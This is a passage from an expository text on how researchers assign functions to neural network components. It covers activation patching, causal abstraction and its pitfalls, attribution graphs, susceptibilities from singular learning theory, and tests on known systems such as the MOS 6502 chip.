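An ablation shows what a system loses without a component. Researchers can also leave the component in place and set its activity to a chosen value to see what difference it makes. Suppose it is warm and the engineer forces part B of the heating controller to read 0.9, as it would in the cold. If the heating comes on, part B controls it and isn't just an indicator lamp, which could be lit without changing anything else.

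This test also keeps the engineer from mistaking the controller's power supply for a thermometer. Removing the supply would stop the heating, but setting its output on a warm day to its cold-day value would change nothing, because the output is the same on both days.

### Activation patching

In language models, researchers use activation patching. They run a model on one text and replace some of its activity with activity saved from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The model's activity on this prompt reflects that the text is in English, that it is about the Colosseum, and that it states where something is. An ablation can do damage by disrupting any of these. Patching in activity from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while activity from the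 Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language instead.

To find the components that deal with the landmark, a researcher would:

1. run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activity of every component;
2. run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output;
3. run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but replace one component's activity with the activity saved from the Louvre prompt;
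4. measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris";
5. repeat the last two steps for the other components.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the difference between two logits shows how much more probable one token is than the other. Here are some invented results for two attention heads:

| Run | Logit of "Paris" minus logit of "Rome" | Recovery |
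|---|---|---|
| Louvre prompt | 4 | 1 |
| Colosseum prompt | −4 | 0 |
| Colosseum prompt, head A patched | 2 | 0.75 |
| Colosseum prompt, head B patched | −3.2 | 0.1 |

The recovery score is

(patched − Colosseum) / (Louvre − Colosseum),

which for head A is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75. Patching head A is enough to change the answer to "Paris", while patching head B makes little difference.

Contrary to *PatchLens* (2026), an unchanged output doesn't always mean that the relevant information is somewhere else. If a model changes its answer only when two heads give the same signal, patching either one alone will do nothing, even though both carry the information. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend considering patching in both directions. Researchers can copy activity from a run that works into one that fails, to see what restores the behaviour, or copy it from the failing run into the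 working one, to see what breaks it.

| How two parts combine | Working activity into the failing run | Failing activity into the working run |
|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | Neither part restores the behaviour alone | Either part breaks it |
| Either is enough | Either part restores the behaviour | Neither part breaks it alone |

A high recovery score doesn't show that a component does the whole job. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". If researchers run the model on two random words and patch in only the neuron's activity from "Nobel Peace", the model still predicts "Prize". That activity already reflects the head's copying, so researchers could easily overlook the head.

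The choice of prompts also limits which roles a researcher can find. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal components that distinguish the two people, but not a component that makes the answer a country, since both answers are countries.

### Swapping the variables of an algorithm

Patching gives stronger evidence for a label if the researcher first writes down an algorithm and uses it to predict the result of each patch. Researchers call this test an interchange intervention. They can give a component the label of a variable in the algorithm if swapping the component's value between inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

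Take a network that receives four items and has to say whether the first two match each other in the same way as the last two do. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm first works out a variable V, whether the first pair matches, and then compares V with the result for the second pair. Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain component holds V, but worries that it might just hold the final answer. She runs the network on A A B B, for which the answer is "yes", and patches in the component's activity from other inputs:

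| Source of the patch | Answer for the source | Prediction if the component holds V | Prediction if it holds the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C D E | yes | no | yes |
| C C D E | no | yes | no |

The label "V" predicts that the network will answer "no" with the patch from A C D E, although it answers "yes" to both inputs without a patch. Few other labels would predict this "no", so observing it would be good evidence for "V".

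Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that have the predicted effect. If every possible swap of the algorithm's variables matches a change in the network, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This test is much stricter than matching the arrows between modules, which allowed Armstrong's "beliefs" and "preferences" to trade places.

The network may spread V over many neurons. In 2023, Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which rotates the activation space, swaps the values along some of the new axes, and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. In a small network trained on the matching task, they found a very close fit to the algorithm, but only along directions that combined several neurons.

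### A pathway the network does not normally use

Searching for a direction this way can produce a convincing result for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three units. An input x sets the units to x, 0 and x, and the output is

0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3,

which always equals x. Only unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0.

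Now suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activity from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The two runs differ along this direction because unit 1 is 4 higher in the run on 5. The patch splits this difference equally between the two units, adding 2 to each.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
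| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output is 5, as if the researcher had patched unit 3, so she might label this direction "the input". But patching this direction worked by switching on unit 2, which is never active in an ordinary run.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using Kevin Wang and colleagues' task of completing a sentence in which John gives something to Mary. Some attention heads signal whether the repeated name (John) came first or second, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name (Mary). An MLP, which is a block of ordinary neurons, sits between these two groups of heads. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributes little to the task, but distributed alignment search still found a direction in it that seemed to carry the signal. For comparison, the researchers also searched the residual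 stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

Researchers patched activity between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names and measured how much the model's preference for the correct name fell. On their scale, 0% means no change and 100% means the preference disappeared.

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
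| Only the part of it that later computation uses | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the rest of the model. Most of the MLP direction's apparent effect depended on its component in those dimensions, much as the patch in the small network depended on unit 1. Replacing the MLP's whole state made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests, so the search method can work.

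Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP may instead contain two subspaces that both carry the signal but normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely because the same kind of direction should exist in almost any MLP between two communicating parts. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where a signal can't bypass the patch, and checking more than the model's output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as ordinary facts about how networks represent information. Their main argument is that the test for an illusion also rejects unit 3, the correct answer in the three-unit network. Raising unit 3 by 2 and lowering unit 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of unit 3's direction lies in a dimension that has no effect. If one removes that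 part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the supposedly illusory direction, so the correct one does worse. (Stretching what is left of each direction back to its full length gives 5 for both, which doesn't separate them either.)

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would treat as finding nothing, since they often see much higher rates in their own work. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that halves the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), so the two sides may be closer than the word "illusion" suggests.

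The reply shows that removing the ineffective dimensions is not a reliable test on its own, but the result for the whole MLP doesn't depend on that test. When the researchers gave the MLP exactly the activity it would have had for the other sentence, the model's prediction did not move towards the other name. "Position of the repeated name" therefore describes what the MLP direction can do when a researcher drives it, but is a poor label for what the MLP contributes in an ordinary run.

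### Matching any network to any algorithm

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but a network might encode a variable in a more complicated way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers allow any reversible mapping between a layer's activity and the algorithm's variables. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, at least for swaps of values that actual inputs can produce, if:

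- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always put each layer in different states, so no layer loses information about the input;
- for every possible output, each layer has some state that would produce it;
- the network has enough neurons in the right order to give each of the algorithm's variables a place;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the mapping can identify the input from the layer's state and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. When a researcher replaces the value of one of these variables, the mapping can put the layer into a state that produces the output the algorithm requires. The match is then perfect, but the mapping has performed the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

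Sutter and colleagues also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the name-completion task, using an algorithm whose single inner variable is whether the sentence repeats its first name or its second. With a flexible mapping, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% in randomly initialized, untrained models. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task, because these models can't do it at all. In the largest model, the most flexible mapping fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

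Restricting the mapping makes the test informative again. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations, the accuracy rose roughly as the model's performance did and came close to 100% only at the end of training. However, researchers can justify this restriction only if they have reason to think the network stores the variable along straight directions, and some networks seem to store some variables in other ways. Even the rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that the rotations had learned part of the task.

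Restricting the mapping to rotations can also change the role a researcher assigns to a layer. In a small network trained on the matching task, the variable V could be found in all three layers with flexible mappings, but rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones. A researcher who used only rotations might conclude that the network no longer uses V by the third layer.

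Another safeguard is to test the mapping on new material. The flexible mapping failed when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that it will work on inputs it wasn't fitted to. Researchers can also check whether a copy of the network with random weights scores just as well, much as Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with their shuffled copies.

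### Attribution graphs

Researchers can use an interchange intervention only if they have an algorithm to test, and nobody has one for most of what a language model does. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, try to draw a labelled diagram of the steps directly from the model. They call it an attribution graph.

The researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLPs. It has features like those of a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from the model's state, so its features can replace the MLPs. Each feature reads the state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

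For a single prompt, the researchers then add back whatever the substitute gets wrong and hold the model's attention weights fixed. The result gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, and the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions:

contribution = activity of the earlier feature × strength of the connection.

The graph's nodes are the features, the words of the prompt, the corrections and the possible outputs, and its arrows are the contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the parts of the graph that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so the researchers group similar features and name each group.

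In one example, researchers gave an 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The simplified graph of the model's computation has a group of features for each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each group activates another for outputting that word's first letter in the right position, and these in turn activate a group called "say DAG". Groups for being inside an acronym and for the N that has already appeared also contribute to the output. The researchers named the "Digital" features after the text that activates them, and the "say DAG" features after the token they make more probable.

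The corrections guarantee agreement with the model's output, so that agreement is not evidence for these labels. The researchers therefore test the graphs by pushing the original model's activity along a feature's direction and checking whether other features and the output change as expected from the arrows. In the acronym example, suppressing the "Digital" features should weaken the features for saying D, and then the output "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues report that the results of such tests generally agreed with the graphs across prompts, with some deviations.

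Without the corrections, the largest substitute for the 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. This was a fairly hard test because the researchers had excluded prompts on which the model was more than 80% confident.

The graphs also can't show why an attention head attended to a particular word, only what information it moved, because the researchers hold the attention weights fixed. "National", for example, has almost no influence in the acronym graph, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend.

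Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws the graphs for publicly available models, and described the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps.

### Stimulating the face area

Neuroscientists can drive a small patch of a person's brain with an electric current, though they can't copy activity from one moment of the person's life into another. They usually stimulate patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, researchers stimulated 52 sites in the fusiform area, 24 of which had responded selectively to faces. The patients looked at a person's face and reported whether it changed. Some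 said the face became distorted, but only when the current was real rather than a sham, and only at some of the face-selective sites.

Brain imaging shows that the fusiform face area responds to faces, but it would also respond to them if it only reflected work done elsewhere. The stimulation results show that changing its activity can change what a person sees. The sham trials make it less likely that the patients were reporting what they expected, and the results from the 28 other sites suggest that the effect depends on where in the fusiform area the current is applied.

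However, the researchers call these reports anecdotal because they had little time at the bedside and couldn't use the controls of a normal experiment. The patients also looked only at faces, so their reports can't settle the dispute over whether the area is specialised for faces or for any objects that people have learned to tell apart.

Electrical stimulation is much cruder than patching, because it doesn't reproduce the activity that another face would cause. Its effects also spread. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes a single patient with electrodes in many face-responsive parts of the brain. Stimulating any of four face-selective regions, three of them in the fusiform gyrus, made distant regions less selective for faces, including some in the other half of the brain. When a patient sees a distorted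 face during stimulation, the cause may therefore be a change in one of those distant regions rather than in the region under the electrode.

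## Evidence from changing what a network is trained on

Patching changes a network's activity on one input, but researchers can also ask how a part would differ if the network had been trained on different data. If a language model had been trained on slightly more computer code, for example, some attention heads would probably have changed a lot and others hardly at all. How much each head would change is a clue to what it does.

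In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a way to estimate such changes without retraining the model. They call the estimate a susceptibility.

### How to calculate a susceptibility

Training reduces a network's loss, which measures its errors. For a language model, the loss on one token is

ℓ = −log p(y|x),

where x is the preceding text, y is the token that follows it, and p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to y. The average of ℓ over the training data is L.

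Imagine many copies of the trained model, each with slightly different weights, w. Copies with a lower loss, L(w), are more common, in proportion to exp(−nβL(w)), and an extra pull towards the trained weights, w*, keeps all the copies close to them. The larger nβ is, the rarer copies with a higher loss are. Baker and colleagues set nβ to 30, so a copy whose loss is 0.1 higher is about a twentieth as likely.

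To study one head, they consider copies that differ from the trained model only in that head's weights, and measure how much the difference raises the loss:

φ = L(w) − L(w*).

Now suppose that a small fraction h of the training data is replaced with code. Copies that are good at code become more common, which may change the average of φ. The susceptibility, χ, is the rate at which this average starts to change as h rises from zero, divided by nβ. Baker and colleagues prove that

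χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where ΔL is a copy's loss on code minus its loss on the original data. The covariance, Cov, is positive if φ and ΔL tend to be high in the same copies, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. Nobody has to train on more code, because the formula uses only copies drawn for the original data.

The researchers can also ask what would happen if the training data contained one particular continuation, y after x, slightly more often. They then replace ΔL with ℓ − L:

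χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

Suppose the trained model has an average loss of 3.0 and there are only two copies. L is 3.1 in the first and 3.3 in the second, so φ is 0.1 and 0.3. Here are the results for three invented continuations:

| Continuation | ℓ in copy 1 | ℓ in copy 2 | ℓ − L in copy 1 | ℓ − L in copy 2 | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.8 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −0.03 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
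| C | 2.0 | 2.1 | −1.1 | −1.2 | 0.005 |

For continuation A, φ is 0.1 below its average in the first copy and 0.1 above it in the second, while ℓ − L is 0.3 below its average in the first copy and 0.3 above it in the second. The product of the two deviations is 0.03 in each copy, so the covariance is 0.03 and χ is −0.03.

Damaging the head in ways that raise the overall loss makes A much less probable and B more probable, so the head seems to help predict A and to make B less likely. Baker and colleagues say that a head "expresses" a continuation when its susceptibility is negative, as with A, and "suppresses" it when its susceptibility is positive, as with B.

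Because of the second term, χ can be positive even when the head helps to predict a continuation. The damage makes continuation C slightly less probable, for example, but χ is positive because the loss on C rises by less than the average loss. A positive susceptibility may therefore mean only that a head helps with a continuation less than it helps on average.

In practice, Baker and colleagues use a few hundred copies for each head. To get them, they start at the trained weights and repeatedly take small steps that tend to lower the loss, adding random noise to each step. They consider the quality of this sampling the method's main limitation, because they don't yet understand how its settings affect the results.

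### A faint but consistent separation

The researchers tested the method on a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers, each with eight attention heads. They could compare their results with earlier work, which had already labelled many of the heads. Two heads in the second layer are induction heads. Given "the cat … the", an induction head can find the token that followed the first "the" and copy it, predicting "cat". To do this, it relies on heads in the first layer that record which token came before each token. Together, these first-layer heads and the induction heads are called the induction circuit. The other six heads in the second layer are called "multigram" heads because removing them mainly harmed the prediction of common short sequences.

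Baker and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, such as code, patents and legal opinions. For each layer, they made a table with a row for every token in its context and a column for every head. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the pattern across the columns that accounts for the most variance, then the one that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

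| Share of the variance | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| First component | 95.34% | 99.14% |
| Second component | 1.83% | 0.39% |
| Third component | 0.73% | 0.11% |

The first component involves all the heads about equally. The second component separates the induction circuit from the other heads. In the second layer, the two induction heads have positive values and the six multigram heads have negative values. The tokens at one end of this component mostly complete repeated sequences, and those at the other end are mostly word endings. Baker and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit expresses repeated sequences while the other heads suppress them.

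The separation is very small compared with what the heads share. If every head contributes equally to the first component, that component's share of the variance implies an average correlation between two heads' responses of about 0.95 in the first layer and 0.99 in the second. An induction head's response to a token could therefore be predicted almost perfectly from a multigram head's. "Induction head" here describes a slight difference in how a head responds, and by this measure the heads are hardly selective.

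However, a small difference can be real. There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, and the second component divided them in the way that matched the earlier labels. It also distinguished the induction circuit in three more models that the researchers trained from different random starting weights, and the results barely changed when they drew new samples of tokens. In a separate analysis, they used whole datasets instead of single tokens and included measurements from throughout training. In this analysis, the second component accounted for 10.76% of the variance and distinguished the multigram heads, while the third distinguished the induction heads.

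Part of the shared response may come from how the researchers estimate the covariance. They calculate the average of ℓ − L from separate copies of the model in which all the weights vary. This average differs between tokens but is the same for every head, so it shifts all the heads' susceptibilities for a token in the same direction. The first component contrasts word endings with word starts and spaces, which Baker and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words. They may be right about the model, but the component is weaker evidence about the individual heads.

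The researchers also needed the earlier labels to interpret the results. Without those labels, they would have known that two heads differed slightly from six others on repeated sequences, but not that these heads find an earlier token and copy what followed it. The third component, which involves brackets, is harder to interpret. It includes three heads that earlier ablations had linked to bracket matching, but also one whose role is unclear.

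### Hundreds of patterns in a larger model

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, which has about 14 million parameters. They collected 780,000 tokens with their contexts, 60,000 from each of 13 kinds of text, and calculated every attention head's susceptibility to each token. They then grouped the tokens that produced similar responses across the heads, rather than grouping the heads themselves.

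They first removed the response that all the heads shared, which would otherwise have dominated the comparison. They then linked each token to the tokens with the most similar profiles and searched the graph for groups with few links leading out. This is like grouping a network's neurons by their connections, except that each node is a token in its context.

The search found 510 clusters. A language model wrote a label for each one, and the researchers checked the labels by hand. In most clusters from a random sample of 30, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

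The clusters often separate different uses of the same token. For instance, an asterisk belongs to one group of clusters when it means multiplication and to another when it marks emphasis. The digits "00" fall into one cluster as the minutes in a time and into another as part of a hexadecimal number. Other clusters contain different tokens used in the same way, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. The heads' responses therefore depend on more than which token comes next.

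Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with sparse autoencoder features and found a match for 259 of the 510 (50.8%). They don't expect a perfect correspondence, because a token can activate several features but belongs to only one cluster. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods are so different, but it can't show that they found the same parts of one model. The features came from Pythia-70M, a larger model trained on the same collection of text, so the two methods may have found the same regularities in that text.

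Unlike random groups of tokens, the clusters remained fairly well separated when the researchers recalculated the susceptibilities in larger models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched the larger models for clusters directly, they found only 241 to 358. Larger models presumably haven't learned fewer patterns. The researchers suggest that the sampling is harder and the clusters are more diffuse when a model has more weights and responds to more patterns.

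### From patterns in text to parts of the model

Each of Gordon and colleagues' labels refers to a pattern in the data. The label "months and seasons" describes what is common to a group of tokens that the model's heads respond to in a similar way. It does not show which heads predict months, or whether any head is devoted to them.

Researchers could start to connect a cluster to components by looking at its average profile across the heads. If one head expressed months far more strongly than other tokens, they could reasonably hypothesize that it helps to predict months. They would then have to test this by removing the head, or patching its activity, and checking whether predictions of months worsened more than predictions of other words.

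The two kinds of evidence may disagree. Baker and colleagues compared each token's susceptibility with how much its loss rose when they removed a head, and found almost no correlation. They plotted this for two heads, neither an induction head. They also found no clear relation between a head's average susceptibility to a token and how much its output directly raises that token's score. Susceptibilities may capture something that the other methods miss, since they measure small changes to a head's weights, while ablation removes the head. But researchers can't assume that the model needs a head with a strongly negative susceptibility.

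Simpler measurements might give the same information as susceptibilities. Susceptibilities are closely related to the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely a trained network's weights can change without making it perform worse. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) points out that estimates of this coefficient depend mainly on how steeply the loss rises in each direction around the trained weights. Researchers have to calculate both the coefficient and this steepness to find out whether the coefficient adds anything. The same check would be useful for susceptibilities, which cost Baker and colleagues about $5,000 for a single snapshot of a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

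The most direct test is to change the training data and see what happens. In *Patterning* (2026), researchers did this with a small language model by giving some training examples more influence and others less, according to the second principal component of the susceptibilities. This made the induction circuit form earlier or later. In another experiment, they used the same approach to select which of two algorithms networks learned for checking whether parentheses were balanced.

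These results show that a pattern in the training data affects a part of the model, which the clusters alone can't show. They don't show that the induction circuit produces the model's predictions for repeated sequences, because extra training on those sequences might have changed other parts too. Ablation and patching provide that evidence. The prediction also assumes that ordinary training favours the same weights as the imaginary population of copies, so it could fail because either this assumption or the label is wrong.

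### How roles develop during training

Most labels describe a finished network, but researchers can calculate susceptibilities at any point in training. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) did this for the 3-million-parameter model in *Embryology of a Language Model*. They treated each token's susceptibilities like the gene-expression profile of a cell in an embryo and drew maps that place tokens with similar profiles close together.

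After 900 of the 50,000 training steps, the maps hardly separated different kinds of token. Word starts and word endings moved apart over the next several thousand steps. Tokens that complete repeated sequences separated from the others between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the induction circuit was forming. Over that period, the share of variance among these tokens explained by the second principal component rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. The text was the same throughout, so the separation depends on what the model has learned as well as on the text.

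The maps also showed an unexpected group, made up of spaces that follow many other spaces, which the researchers call the spacing fin. The further out a token lies on the fin, the more spaces come before it, so the model probably has some way of counting them. Wang and colleagues don't know how it does this, and the structure doesn't seem to belong to a few particular heads, so the role of counting spaces hasn't been assigned to any component. The fin may also be prominent because the way this model divides text into tokens makes single spaces unusually common.

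Models trained from four different random starting points produced very similar maps, although the heads with a given role differed between models. The induction heads were the seventh and eighth heads of the second layer in one model, the first in another, and the second and fourth in a third. A head's response profile can still help researchers find the corresponding head in another model.

Wang and colleagues drew their maps with UMAP, a method that reduces many dimensions to two or three and can distort distances. They therefore based their conclusions on large groups and checked them against the original susceptibilities. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) have since used the measure to track the emergence of abilities, such as detecting collisions, in networks that learn about physical systems.

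### How much data a head needs

A model usually sees more data as it trains, so a new role might appear because the model has trained longer or because it has seen enough examples. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated these two explanations by training small versions of BERT on fixed collections of text of different sizes. They measured how often the best head attended from a word to the word it depends on grammatically, or the reverse. Heads that tracked grammar emerged sharply over a certain range of collection sizes.

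To explain this, they analysed a much simpler problem mathematically. A network receives a sequence of tokens, each a long list of numbers, and has to find the one token that contains a signal as well as noise. The others are pure noise. In one version, part of the signal is always the same, and another part is a fixed pattern whose sign flips at random between sequences.

A head that detects the positive pattern tends to miss the token when the sign is negative. Two heads can do better if each detects a different sign. Both heads can use the constant part without specializing.

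What the heads learn depends on the number of training sequences divided by the length of each token's list. When this ratio is low, both heads detect only the constant part. Above a critical ratio, each begins to specialise in one sign. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, this change is a true phase transition, because the heads don't specialise at all below the threshold. When a signal has several parts of different strengths, the heads learn the strongest first and need more data to learn each weaker part.

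If the penalty on large weights is weak, there can also be an intermediate stage in which the heads differ but haven't specialised. Each has fitted different random details of the training data, and neither has learned the flipping pattern. A researcher who saw their different attention patterns might easily give the heads different labels, although the difference has nothing to do with the task. To check, she could train again on a new sample of the same size and see whether the same difference returns.

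Catteau and colleagues also show that, when the penalty on large weights is strong, the same property of the loss determines how much data the first specialisation needs and how long it takes in ordinary training. Some sudden changes during training may therefore happen because the model has seen enough examples. The calculation assumes replica symmetry, which nobody has proved for this problem, but its predictions closely matched the results from trained networks. The evidence for BERT is only an analogy, because a network of finite size can't show a true phase transition.

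### Modules produced by a penalty

Researchers can also keep the data the same and change the training objective. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained networks to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from two binary numbers, a and b. Each network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and a separate output for each answer. In some networks, training also penalised the absolute size of every weight, which tends to reduce unhelpful weights to zero.

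The researchers silenced one weight at a time and measured how much each of the five answers changed. For each rule, they selected roughly the top quarter of the weights in each layer, leaving out any with almost no effect. They then kept only the weights selected for one rule and tested the network on all five. It still applied the chosen rule fairly accurately and did worse on the others. With a strong penalty, far fewer weights were enough to keep accuracy on the chosen rule close to that of the whole network.

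They measured specialisation with a score that is higher when each weight's importance is concentrated on fewer rules. In the deepest block of hidden weights, the median score after training was 0.277 without a penalty, 0.481 with a weak one and 0.883 with a strong one. Doubling the strong penalty did not raise the score further (0.874). These scores come from a quicker estimate of what silencing each weight would do, but actually silencing the weights showed the same trend. The weights nearest the input remained much less specialised, probably because all five rules use the same two input numbers.

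The form of the penalty also mattered. Penalising the square of each weight, which shrinks large weights but doesn't push small ones all the way to zero, produced larger and less specialised groups.

The groups also worked outside the arrangement in which they developed. The researchers used the weights for a + b to get a sum, then gave this sum and a to the weights for ab, which produced a(a + b) without further training. With a strong penalty, this combination was at least as accurate as the original network on that rule. "Addition" is a better label for a group that can add numbers for a new purpose than for one that merely becomes less accurate when damaged. However, the researchers converted the first group's output into a valid input for the second, so the groups didn't connect by themselves.

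These modules aren't necessarily unnatural just because the penalty created them. The researchers didn't specify which weights the network should use for which rule. There is also no neutral way to train a network, since the activation function and the usual penalty on large weights affect how it divides its work too. Brains and cells are also subject to constraints, and a penalty on connections made Clune and colleagues' evolving networks modular as well.

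On Cummins's account, a group of weights that performs the addition has that function whether or not a penalty encouraged the arrangement. The penalty also provides some of the historical evidence that Wright's account requires. It would have shrunk a weight that didn't help towards zero, so the weights that remain are probably there because of what they do.

However, we can learn little from these modules about networks trained without the penalty. Those networks learned the same five rules with much less specialised weights, so the rules don't require separate modules. Finding an "addition module" in a penalised network doesn't show that an ordinary network has one, just as a gene module from bacteria that evolved on an unfamiliar nutrient may not exist in the ordinary strain. The experiment also made specialisation easier by listing the rules in advance and giving each its own output.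 In a language model, a penalty might divide the weights into modules whose functions nobody has named.

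## Tests on systems whose workings are known

When researchers assign a function to part of a brain or a language model, they have no known correct answer to check it against. But they can try the same methods on a system that someone designed, such as a computer chip, and compare the results with the design.

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik made this idea popular in 2002 with a humorous essay, *Can a biologist fix a radio?* In it, biologists shoot metal particles at many identical radios to see which damaged parts stop the music. One laboratory finds that the radio falls silent without its long aerial, and names the aerial the Most Important Component. Another finds the same for a short rod and names it the Really Important Component. The laboratories disagree until someone discovers a switch that determines which part the radio needs. An engineer would know that the aerial receives FM and the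 rod receives AM. Both laboratories' results were correct, but the names they chose don't describe what the parts do.

### A chip that runs video games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a real version of this experiment on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. An early Atari games console used an almost identical chip. Another team had photographed the 6502 under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written a program that simulates each one.

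A transistor is a tiny switch. A few transistors make a logic gate, several gates make an adder, and adders work with registers, which store numbers. An electrical engineer would explain the processor in terms of this hierarchy, and Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to the same explanation.

They used the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as behaviours. The simulation was too slow for actual play, so they studied only the first ten seconds after each game started. They "removed" each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the game still drew its first picture.

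| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| Only one | 186 |

(These counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

A neuroscientist who found such a result in a brain might call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording consider this grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple operations that are not specific to any game. A game is a list of instructions that the processor reads from memory. Suppose that Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that uses a certain kind of subtraction before showing its first picture. A transistor needed for this subtraction will seem to belong to Donkey Kong, although every other program that subtracts the same way needs it too. Similarly, some of the 1,565 transistors that seem to do nothing may be needed for instructions that none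 of the games uses while starting up.

Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from removing transistors if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. They could have programmed the chip to do this, but neuroscientists can rarely find a task that requires the brain to perform only one operation.

### Real patterns with misleading meanings

Jonas and Kording's other methods also found patterns that were easy to misread. A few transistors switched on much more often when the most recent pixel had a particular brightness, which a neuroscientist would call tuning to brightness. The researchers knew from the design that the five transistors they examined had no direct connection with brightness. They suspected that activity and brightness were correlated only because both changed from one stage of the game to the next.

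They also averaged the activity in several areas of the chip, much as a brain scanner pools the activity of many neurons. The averages had rhythms like those of a brain, but in the chip these are by-products of the computation. They then applied Granger causality to the averages, a method that tests whether past activity in one area helps predict later activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. In Pitfall, however, it did not detect the accumulator's effect on the registers.

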